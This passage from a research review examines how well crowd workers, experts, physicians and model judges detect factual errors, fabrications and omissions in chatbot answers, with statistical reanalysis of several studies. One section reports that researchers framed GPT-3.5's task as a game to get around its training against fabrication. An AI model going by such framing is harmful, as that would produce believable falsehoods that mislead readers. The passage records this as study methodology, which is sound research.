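Wu and Aji treat the narrow spread of the human ratings as a sign of indecision and ask how carefully the crowd read. In their table, the crowd's ratings run from 921 to 1091 (their text has 926 to 1086) and the experts' from 832 to 1162. Ties alone can't account for the difference, because the experts had more ties and still had the wider spread. The crowd raters must often have chosen one answer over the other, but their choices cancelled each other out.

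On the 200 shared comparisons, agreement between the crowd and the experts on individual verdicts was barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa 0.08). Agreement was about as low between the experts and GPT-4 (0.09) and between the crowd and GPT-4 (0.11). Only the two models agreed moderately with each other (0.51).

The crowd's and the experts' overall ratings are much more alike than their individual votes. The rankings of the twelve versions by each group's ratings have a rank correlation of about 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much of this agreement comes from length, since both groups generally rated long answers above short ones. They disagreed most about the 100-word answer with several major errors, which the crowd ranked fifth and the experts ranked ninth.

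Reported agreement also depends on how researchers treat ties. Wu and Aji compare their figures with those of Zheng and colleagues (2023), who reported about 80% agreement between models and crowd raters after discarding ties and inconsistent verdicts. When these were included, agreement fell to about 60%.

An answer's position on the screen also had some influence. The paper's introduction describes crowd raters as almost unbiased, but its analysis finds that they clearly favoured the first answer. This hardly matters for the crowd's ratings, because every pair appeared in both orders. The experts favoured the second answer, and in a sample of 200 the two orders may not have balanced out.

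### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji also ran a follow-up with what they call the Multi-Elo Rating System. Raters compared each pair of answers on accuracy (factual correctness and logical consistency), helpfulness (relevance and depth), and language (clarity, grammar and tone), and each quality had its own set of ratings. The idea came from machine translation research, where evaluators have long scored fluency separately from faithfulness to the original.

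The accuracy ratings were:

| Version | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1056 | 1180 | 1200 |
| Correct, 50 words | 963 | 1040 | 1158 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1026 | 1090 | 1120 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | about 1030 | 963 | 794 |
| Several major factual errors, 50 words | 955 | 787 | 746 |
| Grammatical mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1076 | 1018 |

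The crowd's figure of about 1030 follows from the other eleven ratings, because the twelve must average 1000.

The crowd rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (955 against 963), which amounts to a 51% win rate for the correct answer. The experts rated them 787 and 1040, which amounts to 81%. At 100 words, the crowd's ratings of correct answers and those with major errors differed by about 26 points, compared with 66 when the crowd was asked which answer was better, so asking about accuracy did not make the crowd more sensitive to the errors.

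Length did affect the crowd's accuracy ratings. All six long versions were rated between 1015 and 1056, and all six short ones between 955 and 979. The crowd preferred the long error-free answer to the short error-free one on accuracy about 63% of the time. Raters seem to have either treated a fuller answer as more accurate or repeated their general preference when asked about accuracy.

GPT-4's results suggest one reason why. Wu and Aji asked it to judge three qualities, either with a separate prompt for each or with one prompt covering all three. Separate prompts worked better. When asked only about accuracy, GPT-4 rated the short correct answer just 42 points below the long correct one, compared with 386 on the overall question, and above the long answer with one minor error. When one prompt covered all three qualities, GPT-4 rated the answer with the minor error above the short correct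 one on accuracy. The other qualities had affected its accuracy judgments, even though the prompt told it to judge each independently.

The human raters answered all three questions on one screen, much as GPT-4 did with the single prompt, so the follow-up didn't test people who were judging accuracy alone. Nahar and colleagues did ask people to rate accuracy, one answer at a time, and their participants rated the altered answers as less accurate.

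The experts also mixed their judgments of different qualities. They rated the language of 100-word answers with major factual errors at 1010, below that of answers with deliberate spelling mistakes (1039), although the spelling in the factually wrong answers was fine. Their dislike of the content apparently lowered their language ratings. This weakens Wu and Aji's argument that the close resemblance between the experts' accuracy and overall ratings shows that experts put facts first. The two sets would be just as similar if the experts had formed one general impression of each answer and used it for every question.

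The crowd barely distinguished correct answers from ungrammatical ones on language, scoring them 1036 and 991, a win rate of about 56% for the correct answers. The crowd rated helpfulness almost identically for correct answers (1045) and those with major errors (1037), while the experts put them 193 points apart. Under the heading "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!", Wu and Aji recommend caution with crowd ratings and report that the separate questions did not significantly improve them. The similarity of the crowd's ratings justifies the caution, whether the raters missed the errors or didn't mind them.

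### Later tests

Nobody appears to have directly repeated the study with new human raters, though its claim is still repeated. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), for example, says the study showed that both humans and models consistently rewarded better writing and often overlooked factual errors. That summary leaves out the study's clearest contrast, which was between the crowd and the experts. It also says the three-question method made evaluations significantly more reliable, without noting that this did not happen for the crowd.

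The closest recent test with people is *JudgmentBench* (2026), in which raters judged outputs that researchers had designed to have a known order of quality. Raters identified the better output about 67% of the time when they compared two directly, but only 54% of the time when they scored outputs against checklists written by experts. Direct comparisons also recovered the overall order of quality much better, with a rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for the checklist scores.

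That result is evidence that choosing between two answers can identify the better one, though it bears only indirectly on planted falsehoods. Raters agreed with the built-in order in two judgments out of three, which was enough to recover nearly the whole ranking because their individual errors averaged out. Averaging helps only when errors are unsystematic. If most raters prefer longer answers, collecting more votes makes the result reflect that preference more precisely.

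*JudgmentBench* also includes a control for length that a repeat of Wu and Aji's study could use. For 300 matched comparisons, the researchers regenerated the lower-quality output so that the other output became the longer one, and had returning raters judge the new pairs. The same approach would work with a false fact, placed in the longer answer half the time and in the shorter one the other half. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of biases in model judges, also uses pairs made by cutting text, because lengthening an answer mixes the effect of length with the quality of the filler.

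*REPA* (2025) extends the idea of separate questions to natural errors. It uses human preferences and three rating formulas to rank models that write in Russian on particular kinds of error, including factual ones. On factuality, Elo and the related Glicko2 system ranked the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 first, while the Bradley-Terry model ranked the 7-billion-parameter version first. On relevance, each formula ranked a different model first. The choice of formula seems to matter most when models have similar ratings, and in Wu and Aji's crowd ratings several versions are less than 20 points apart.

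## Do raters see the mistakes when asked whether an answer is accurate?

Wu and Aji's crowd raters barely distinguished true answers from false ones, even when a separate question asked about accuracy. Nahar and colleagues' participants distinguished them much more clearly when shown one answer at a time and asked how accurate it was. But other researchers who asked that question have found that mistakes lower ratings by anything from a large amount to almost nothing, so the question alone can't explain the difference between the two studies.

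### How Nahar and colleagues made their false answers

GPT-3.5 wrote every answer in two or three sentences, which is short for long-form writing. To get around the model's training against fabrication, Nahar and colleagues framed the task as a game that the model would win by producing false content. They told it to change small details or add "an exciting twist" for a minor fabrication, and to make "substantial and noticeable fabrications or twists" for a major one. Both kinds had to be believable. The researchers kept a question only if two models both judged that the true answer did not follow from either false version.

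| Question | True answer | Minor fabrication | Major fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the sun seen from space? | white | a pale violet hue, introduced with "surprisingly" | neon green, "a closely guarded secret of space agencies worldwide" |
| How did Napoleon's height compare with the average? | 5 feet 6.5 inches, slightly below average | 5 feet 4 inches, notably shorter than average, hence the nickname "Little Corporal" | 7 feet 2 inches, towering over other men, "contrary to popular belief" |

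The false versions differ from the true ones in tone as well as fact. A reader who knows nothing about the sun could still distrust a sentence about a secret kept by space agencies. The minor fabrication in the Napoleon example repeats a popular myth about his height, so a reader who believes the myth will rate the false answer as accurate however carefully they read. Other questions may have the same problem, because TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat falsehoods that people commonly believe.

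### What the participants noticed

Half the participants (212) saw a tag with each answer that warned of possible inaccuracies about "people, places, or facts". The other 207 saw the same answers without the tag. Ratings of 4 or 5 meant that a participant thought the answer somewhat or completely accurate, 3 meant unsure, and 1 or 2 meant inaccurate. Counting ratings of 1 or 2 as flags gives these results:

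| Answer | Mean rating, no warning | Mean rating, warning | Flagged, no warning | Flagged, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| Minor fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

Across both groups the means were 3.99, 3.21 and 2.43. The effect of the version on the ratings had a partial eta squared of 0.59. This statistic is the variation due to an effect, divided by that variation plus the unexplained remainder:

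partial η² = SS(effect) / (SS(effect) + SS(error))

SS stands for sum of squared deviations. Here the calculation leaves out stable differences between people, such as a habit of giving high ratings. It also uses each participant's average over six answers of the same kind, which reduces the noise in single ratings. A value of 0.59 is very large, but it describes these averages. On single answers, participants without the warning flagged only a quarter of the minor fabrications and rated half of them as accurate.

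Nahar and colleagues describe detection as near or below chance, which they put at 40% because two of the five points on the scale count as a correct flag. This assumes that a guessing participant picks all five points equally often, but participants leaned heavily towards "accurate" and flagged true answers less than 9% of the time. That false-alarm rate is therefore a better baseline. Subtracting it from the detection rates leaves about 17 percentage points for minor fabrications and 40 for major ones, so participants detected some of both, although they missed most of the minor ones.

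Likes and dislikes followed a similar pattern. Participants liked 71% of the true answers, 52% of those with minor fabrications and 34% of those with major ones, and disliked 10%, 28% and 48%. Sharing varied much less (15%, 12% and 11%), with no reliable difference between the two kinds of fabrication. Likes resemble the feedback that chatbot companies collect from users. Participants gave them before rating accuracy, which suggests that people can penalise false answers without a prompt to think about accuracy. But each participant went through 18 answers and probably came to expect the accuracy question after the first one or two, which weakens this evidence.

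When asked afterwards why they had judged answers to be fabricated, 71% of participants chose "unverifiable claims" from a list, 58% chose logical errors and 58% chose a lack of common sense. A reader can often spot any of these problems without knowing the right answer. These responses fit the suspicion that the wording gave many fabrications away, though people's accounts of their own reasoning are weak evidence.

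### Does a warning help?

The warning lowered ratings for false answers and left those for true answers unchanged. The drop was small, about 0.2 standard deviations for minor fabrications and 0.3 for major ones, going by the reported test statistics. The interaction between warning and type of answer, which measures whether the warning affected true and false answers differently, had a partial eta squared of 0.01.

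The result is still encouraging because the general warning helped people tell false answers from accurate ones, when it could easily have made them distrust everything. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate rose from 17 to 24 points for minor fabrications and from 40 to 49 for major ones. Warned participants also disliked more of the false answers, but the warning had no reliable effect on what they liked or shared, so a company that trained its model only on likes would have gained little from the warning.

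The comparison may understate the effect of a warning. According to their ethics statement, Nahar and colleagues told all participants that a machine had written the texts and that some might contain fabrications. If they said so at the start, the group without the tag had also received a warning, though a less prominent one.

Warnings can also come from the chatbot. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, a teaching chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply, so the warnings didn't show learners which answers to check. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed.

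### Does searching help?

Nahar and three colleagues tested web search as an aid in *Catch Me if You Search*. This time GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote the answers, under a plain set of rules instead of the game. The 560 participants, again from Prolific, each rated nine answers, three of each kind, and their confidence in each judgement.

Raters were randomly assigned to three groups. A control group of 191 saw only the question and answer. Another 192 also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for the question. The remaining 177 had to search for themselves. The question was already typed into a search bar, and they could edit it before searching. They then uploaded a screenshot of what they found.

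| Answer | Accuracy: control | Accuracy: results supplied | Accuracy: own search | Confidence: control | Confidence: results supplied | Confidence: own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Minor fabrication | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Major fabrication | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |

Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of false answers. Supplied results lowered them by 0.36 standard deviations for minor fabrications and 0.38 for major ones, and participants' own searches lowered them by 0.30 and 0.37. These effects are somewhat larger than those of the warning in the earlier study. Search roughly doubled the gap in ratings between true answers and minor fabrications, from 0.32 points in the control group to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with participants' own searches.

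Even so, the average rating of a minor fabrication stayed above 3, the middle of the scale. The researchers found at least one correct answer in about 91% of the search results, whether participants were given the results or found them themselves, so many people evidently had the correction on their screen and still leaned towards believing the false answer. They may not have read the results closely, or may have thought a small discrepancy unimportant.

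Only participants who searched for themselves rated true answers higher than the control group did (by 0.26 standard deviations). The researchers suggest that people discount evidence a system supplies for its own answer. Uneven dropout could also explain the result. If the researchers split their 600 recruits evenly, the group that had to search lost about 23 participants to incomplete or otherwise unusable submissions, compared with 9 and 8 in the other groups. Those who remained may have been slightly more diligent.

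The paper concludes that doing their own searches made participants more confident about all kinds of answer, but its tests only partly support this. Compared with the control group, participants who searched for themselves were reliably more confident only about true answers. They were reliably more confident about major fabrications only when compared with participants who were given results. Participants in every group were least confident about minor fabrications, which suggests that some who didn't flag them had doubts.

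The paper also describes the effect of the fabrications as greatest when raters were given search results, based on an F statistic of 131, compared with 113 when they searched for themselves and 80 in the control group. But F grows with sample size, and converting these values to partial eta squared gives 0.31, 0.30 and 0.22. By that measure, the two kinds of search worked about equally well. The interaction between search and type of answer had a partial eta squared of about 0.03, so access to search helped modestly overall.

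Participants who had search results also rated the chatbot itself lower, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55 in the control group. If a company adds search results to help users catch errors, its users may like the product less.

### Plainer mistakes, and one answer each

The largest study found a much smaller effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, recruited 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly, through the polling company YouGov. Each saw a screenshot of a single chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. Half a dozen short texts carried the whole experiment, a correct and an incorrect answer on each of three topics:

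| Topic | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Care of a snake plant | water sparingly, indirect sunlight or partial shade | water every day, direct sunlight |
| Acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with 4 newtons | 2 metres per second squared | 8 metres per second squared |
| Starting dose of labetalol for high blood pressure | 100 mg twice daily | 500 mg twice daily |

Participants rated accuracy on the same kind of five-point scale as in the Nahar studies. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63, a difference of 0.15 points or 0.16 standard deviations. The sample was large enough that chance could shift this difference by only about 0.05 points either way, so the effect is real but very small. On average, people rated answers containing a fivefold overdose and a plant-killing watering schedule as fairly accurate. Among participants who saw some indication of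 the chatbot's confidence, the main part of the sample, the effect did not differ reliably between topics, even though readers could have checked the physics answer with a little school knowledge.

These errors involve no secrets or surprises. The false dosage answer repeats the true one with larger numbers, and still ends by advising the reader to consult a professional. Warren and colleagues' true and false answers are therefore much closer to minimal pairs than Nahar and colleagues' are.

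Warren and colleagues also tested ways to help readers detect mistakes. Some participants saw a label, speech bubble or percentage giving the chatbot's confidence as high or low, and others saw source icons, with or without a sentence about how far the sources agreed. High-confidence answers averaged 3.77 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62, the same 0.15-point gap as between correct and incorrect answers. But the confidence indicators appeared with right and wrong answers alike, so relying on them did not help readers find mistakes. Source icons alone made no reliable difference to accuracy ratings, and they gave readers much less to check against than a page of search results.

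After participants rated the answer, Warren and colleagues told them whether it was correct. Trust then differed by 1.9 standard deviations between correct and incorrect answers, compared with 0.08 beforehand. Participants clearly minded errors once they knew about them, so indifference probably doesn't explain their mild ratings. The comparison is a little unfair, since telling people that an answer was wrong just before asking how much they trust it encourages a low score.

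### Learners who could check

People might look harder for mistakes in material they are trying to learn. Tiffany Li of the Stevens Institute of Technology and her collaborators tested this in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), using a statistics chatbot programmed to make particular factual errors. According to the university's own account, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), the 177 college students and adult learners could use an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

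Learners had on average about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Some may have noticed a mistake and not reported it, since reporting takes effort. But most probably didn't notice the errors, because on practice problems where the chatbot had misled them, they got 25 to 30% right, compared with 60 to 66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors.

Some learners said they checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. Someone who knows little statistics will notice few conflicts. People who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported more of its errors, which fits the small benefit of warnings in the first Nahar study.

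Students who know that an answer contains mistakes do better, though still not very well. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 power-engineering students had to find three errors that ChatGPT o1 had made on its own in one problem. Eleven found all three, seven found none, and the class found 50 of a possible 90 (56%). One student had first worked the problem independently, reached the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, and didn't know how to continue.

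### Why the results differ so much

The studies used different scales, but each allows an estimate of how often a true answer would beat a false one. For Nahar and colleagues, the estimate compares one rating of a true answer with one of a false answer, both drawn at random from raters who received no warning. The true answer wins if its rating falls in a higher category (from highest to lowest: accurate, unsure, inaccurate), and a tie counts as half a win. For Warren and colleagues, the estimate assumes that the ratings follow a bell curve. The figures for Wu and Aji's crowd come from their Elo ratings.

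| Study | Judgement | Mistake | Estimated win rate of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji, crowd | which of two answers is better | one minor error | 52% |
| Wu and Aji, crowd | which of two answers is better | several major errors | 59% |
| Wu and Aji, crowd | which of two answers is more accurate | several major errors | 54% |
| Nahar and colleagues | accuracy of one answer | minor fabrication | 63% |
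| Nahar and colleagues | accuracy of one answer | major fabrication | 76% |
| Warren and colleagues | accuracy of one answer | wrong advice, result or dose | 55% |

Asking raters directly about accuracy doesn't seem to determine whether they notice mistakes. Wu and Aji's crowd raters and Warren and colleagues' participants were both asked about it, and both groups barely penalised the mistakes. Nahar and colleagues' participants liked false answers less even before they rated accuracy.

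Judging one answer at a time doesn't explain the gap either, since Warren and colleagues' participants did that too. But they saw only one answer in total. Someone who rates 18 answers, a third of them true, can compare them and learn what a suspicious one looks like. Wu and Aji's raters could also compare answers, but they could easily choose by length without checking facts. Under the same instructions, Wu and Aji's experts preferred the correct 100-word answer to one with major errors much more clearly than the other raters did, so the paired format doesn't prevent people from noticing mistakes.

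The platform may explain some of the difference. Nahar and colleagues chose Prolific because earlier research had found its workers more attentive than those on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Wu and Aji used. They also discarded 88 of 507 submissions, more than half of them because the location data matched another participant's. Careless raters could well have blurred Wu and Aji's results. But Warren and colleagues used neither platform, and their result was as flat as Wu and Aji's.

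Question difficulty also matters. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer. Participants who saw only the model's answer agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. The researchers attribute this to their choice of questions and don't expect it to hold in general. But it does show that people can agree with wrong answers more often than right ones when the wrong answers are more plausible.

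Being crude can't be enough to get a mistake noticed, because Wu and Aji's major errors included recommending ten cups of coffee a day to cure stress. But those errors appeared among other advice in answers of 50 or 100 words, whereas a neon-green sun is the whole answer to a question about the sun's colour. Warren and colleagues' errors also concerned the main point of the question, but they were plainly worded, and participants mostly accepted them.

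The sensational wording is therefore a strong candidate to explain the large drops in ratings that Nahar and colleagues found. The follow-up gives this explanation some support. Without the game prompt and its "exciting twist", minor fabrications lowered the control group's ratings by 0.32 points instead of 0.69, and major ones by 0.97 instead of 1.42. But the models and the number of answers per person had also changed, so the prompt may not be responsible for the difference. None of these experiments gave people the same false fact in both plain and sensational wording, so we can't tell how much of the detection depended on the facts.

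## Do tone, length, missing content and formatting change what raters notice?

Sensational wording probably helped Nahar and colleagues' participants spot false answers. Confident wording may make them harder to spot, because people tend to believe confident-sounding text. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this with crowd raters, who marked the fewest factual errors in the most assertive answers. The evidence on length, missing content and formatting is thinner.

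### Tone

Hosking and colleagues had five models write 1,500 answers in total, to prompts asking for product descriptions, how-to advice and summaries of news articles. A fifth of the answers had no added instruction. For the rest, the researchers put one of four hidden instructions in front of the prompt. One told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". A third asked for simple words, as if to a child, and a fourth asked for technical language.

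Three separate groups of Prolific workers judged the answers. The first gave overall scores from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The second marked seven kinds of error as present or absent. The third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was.

Nobody planted any errors. To estimate how many mistakes the answers really contained, the three researchers marked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the two sets of marks for factual errors were:

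| Hidden instruction | Marked as false by the crowd | Marked as false by the researchers | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 12 of 59 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 6 of 48 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 14 of 57 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 15 of 60 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 11 of 59 |

Hosking and colleagues give only the percentages, and the counts are the whole numbers that reproduce them.

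The crowd reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers in every row. The crowd found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, and the researchers found the reverse. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Complexity made little difference to how many errors the crowd reported.

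The researchers' own marks are only weak evidence that assertive answers contained more errors, because they cover so few answers per row. The gap between assertive and cautious answers in those marks is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7.5. The crowd's marks are stronger evidence because they cover all 1,500 answers. The crowd flagged about three times as many errors in cautious answers as in assertive ones (7.1% against 2.2%), a gap of about 2.6 standard errors, and nothing in the researchers' marks suggests that the cautious answers contained more errors. Answers with no added instruction fall between these two groups and don't clearly differ from either, so the data can't show whether assertive wording made raters less watchful or cautious wording made them suspicious.

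Lack of time explains part of the crowd's under-reporting. Raters were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read two answers and consider seven kinds of error in each, so few could have looked up more than a fact or two.

Lack of time for searching can't be the whole explanation, though. Raters also had to mark "inconsistency", where an answer misrepresents information in the request, such as a summary that changes what the article said. They had the article on their screen, but crowd raters marked inconsistencies in only 2.6% of the assertive answers, while the researchers marked them in 19.3%. For the cautious answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%. Crowd raters also missed repetition in the assertive answers (1.2%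 against 10.5%), which they could have found by reading to the end.

The hidden instructions changed the content of answers as well as their tone. Models refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5% without that instruction. Hosking and colleagues print answers that the model Command 52B gave to a question about making sloe gin. With no added instruction, it gave a recipe with 500 grams of sloes, cinnamon, cloves and nutmeg. Told to be assertive, it gave a different recipe, with half a cup of sloes boiled in sugar and water. Told to be cautious, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater who marks these answers differently may be reacting to their content rather than their tone.

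The researchers were also poor stand-ins for independent experts, and they acknowledge that their marks are "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". They knew the hypothesis and could recognise an assertive answer on sight, so they couldn't have marked the answers blind. An experiment with planted errors would avoid both difficulties. Researchers would put the same false sentence in a confident and a hedged version of one answer, then compare how often raters notice it. Park and colleagues built material of roughly this kind, with confident, neutral and hedged versions of the same flawed reasoning.

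#### Assertiveness and overall scores

Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with rated assertiveness, which statistically accounts for almost half of their variance (0.68² = 0.46). The correlation with complexity was weaker, at 0.53.

Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is uncertain, since good answers may strike people as more assertive. The rating question makes this more likely, because it asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a rater would call a good answer persuasive. The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause. Answers written under the assertive instruction scored only slightly higher than those with no instruction, while the cautious ones scored worst. This effect is much weaker than the 0.68 correlation suggests, and refusals or unhelpful answers could account for some of the cautious answers' low scores.

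The researchers also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command at the same level of quality. They take this as preliminary evidence that training on human preferences increases assertiveness, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the training was responsible.

#### How little a factual error costs

In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Raters in one group marked ten kinds of error, those in another gave scores, and the researchers fitted

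score ≈ b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀

where each e is 1 if the answer contained that kind of error and 0 if it didn't, and each w is the resulting change in score. They used Lasso regression, which adds a penalty of α × (|w₁| + … + |w₁₀|) to the error of the fit, with α = 0.01, so that weak predictors drop out altogether. Refusals had by far the largest effect. Factual errors and inconsistencies did lower the score, but by much less.

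The penalty distorts these weights. In the usual form of Lasso, if the kinds of error occur independently, it shrinks the weight of an error that appears in a share p of answers by about α/(p(1 − p)). The crowd marked factual errors in about 6% of the 900 answers, so the penalty reduced their weight by roughly 0.18 points. An error found in only 1% of answers would have to lower scores by more than a point to get any weight, which is probably why harmful content and bad grammar appeared not to matter. Refusals were rarer than factual errors, so the penalty shrank their weight more, but it was still the largest, so the ranking of refusal above factuality holds. Factual errors probably lower scores by somewhat more than the published weight suggests.

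The weight also depends on the crowd's marks, and the crowd missed most of the errors the researchers found in the later experiment. At best, the weight measures how far scores fell when another rater had spotted a mistake, so it can't show how errors that nobody marked affected scores.

Raters had trouble separating accuracy from general quality too. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed some of them a model's answer to a different prompt. The instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, so a correct answer to the wrong prompt should not have lost marks for accuracy. Raters nevertheless marked such answers as less factual and more self-contradictory. Similarly, Wu and Aji's experts marked down the language of answers whose facts were wrong.

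Hosking and colleagues report a priming effect that could help. Raters who had just checked an answer against a list of possible errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than scores from raters who saw no list. But in the first group the same person marked the errors and gave the score, and one person's judgements agree with each other more than two people's do, even without a list. To measure priming, researchers would have to compare both groups' scores with errors marked by a third party, or with planted errors.

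### Length

Wu and Aji's crowd raters preferred 100-word answers to 50-word ones whatever mistakes they contained. This preference doesn't show whether raters miss more mistakes in longer texts. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that with planted errors in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* and found that raters detected them best in medium-length texts, but the study's design leaves many other explanations possible.

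The 24 participants worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and logistics, and earned $70 an hour, far more than crowd raters do. Each judged 15 explanations that GPT-5 had written for items from the Watson-Glaser test, a long-established measure of critical thinking that employers use in hiring. One item states that freedom of speech is an important right in modern society, and the test-taker decides whether this assumes that free speech hasn't always been important to democracy. GPT-5 wrote that the statement concerns only the present, so the assumption isn't necessary.

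Eight of the explanations were correct. In the other seven, Friedman and colleagues reversed the final conclusion but left the reasoning unchanged. A reader could find the mistake without outside knowledge because the conclusion contradicted the reasoning.

The explanations were 42 to 150 words long, and the researchers sorted them into a short, a medium and a long third. The table gives the model's estimates of how often participants rejected the flawed and the correct explanations, with 95% confidence intervals for the flawed ones.

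| Length | Rejected when flawed | Rejected when correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% (12.7% to 42.2%) | 28.5% | −4 points |
| Medium | 54.2% (36.2% to 71.3%) | 18.9% | 35 points |
| Long | 30.7% (16.9% to 49.1%) | 20.5% | 10 points |

The pattern is stronger after subtracting false alarms. Participants rejected the short correct explanations slightly more often than the short flawed ones, so they did no better than chance on short texts. Even at medium length, they missed nearly half of the reversed conclusions. Many participants wrote that they noticed "a switch at the end", but Friedman and colleagues report that people generally accepted the conclusion they were shown.

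The seven flawed explanations were too few to support a claim about length. Each of the three length groups has only two or three, and each group covers different puzzles. If the medium texts happened to contain the most glaring reversals, the table would look the same. GPT-5 also set the length of each explanation, and it may write more when a puzzle is harder. The statistical model allows each question its own baseline difficulty, but it can't fully separate length from difficulty because every question appears at only one length.

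The intervals are wide. On the model's log-odds scale, medium and short texts differ by about 2.3 standard errors, and medium and long texts by about 1.8. Even these figures probably overstate the evidence, because the model has no term for differences between participants and so treats one person's 15 judgements as if they came from 15 people. Friedman and colleagues had predicted that medium texts would do best, which counts in their favour, but they based the prediction on a rather different task, in which people took notes with different amounts of AI help.

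Their "long" texts are also short compared with modern chatbot answers. The longest had 150 words and a single thread of argument, while an ordinary chatbot answer about a medical condition might have 400 words and thirty separate claims. The number of claims may matter more than the number of words. If a rater has time to check three claims, picks them at random and always recognises a false one, they would find a single planted error 30% of the time in an answer with ten claims, but 10% of the time in an answer with thirty.

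Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores rose with length until answers became repetitive, and that crowd raters marked factual errors more often in short and long answers than in medium-length ones. The second finding doesn't really conflict with Friedman and colleagues' result, although that result would suggest the opposite pattern if the marks reflected detection. The answers contained natural errors, and Hosking and colleagues didn't hold their number constant across lengths.

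A convincing test would put the same false sentence into versions of one answer at, say, 50, 150 and 400 words, and would vary whether it came near the beginning or the end. Friedman and colleagues recommend a similar design for future work, with the same information presented in 50, 100 and 150 words. That would test the effect of wordiness. A separate experiment, in which the longer versions add true claims, would test how raters cope with having more to check.

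### Missing content

Short answers usually leave something out, and raters may dislike the omission rather than the length. Experiments that delete content from long answers and ask people to rate the result seem to be rare. In the studies described so far, raters mostly had no way to report missing information. Hosking and colleagues' ten error types include repetition and irrelevance but not omission. A rater who noticed that an answer about a gout drug omitted a dangerous interaction could only lower the overall score.

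The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where doctors increasingly review notes and messages that a model has drafted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures for how often people catch omissions. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, and about the same share of outright errors. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 draft replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. That makes 80 chances to catch a mistake, divided between omissions and outright errors. If they were divided evenly, the standard error on each rate would be about 7 percentage points, and the experiment could easily miss a real difference of 10 or 15 points.

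*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, says that omissions may be harder to spot than other errors. A physician who knows the subject and has the patient's message can check a reply against the points it should cover, but a crowd rater reading about an unfamiliar illness doesn't know what those points are.

The other figures that Fox and colleagues cite also come from favourable conditions. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, which Fox and colleagues call an optimistic upper bound. In another, twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words in reports, with individual rates between 42% and 92%. Those missing words could be detected from the text itself, whereas an answer that leaves out a whole fact may not look odd. Lay raters who read a long answer without a source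 would presumably detect omissions at a rate well below any of these, but this has not been tested.

#### Model judges are a poor guide here

In their own experiments, Fox and colleagues had model judges compare clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one intact note and one flawed one. The flawed note lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had an added or altered fact in the other 202. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact one, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge setups, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones.

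Models also fail this way on simpler material. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), two smaller models reviewed lists of acceptable answers that researchers had altered. The models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries the researchers had added, but only 10% and 15% of the right entries the researchers had removed. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study showed no such gap, so using a model judge to predict how people respond to deletions could be badly misleading.

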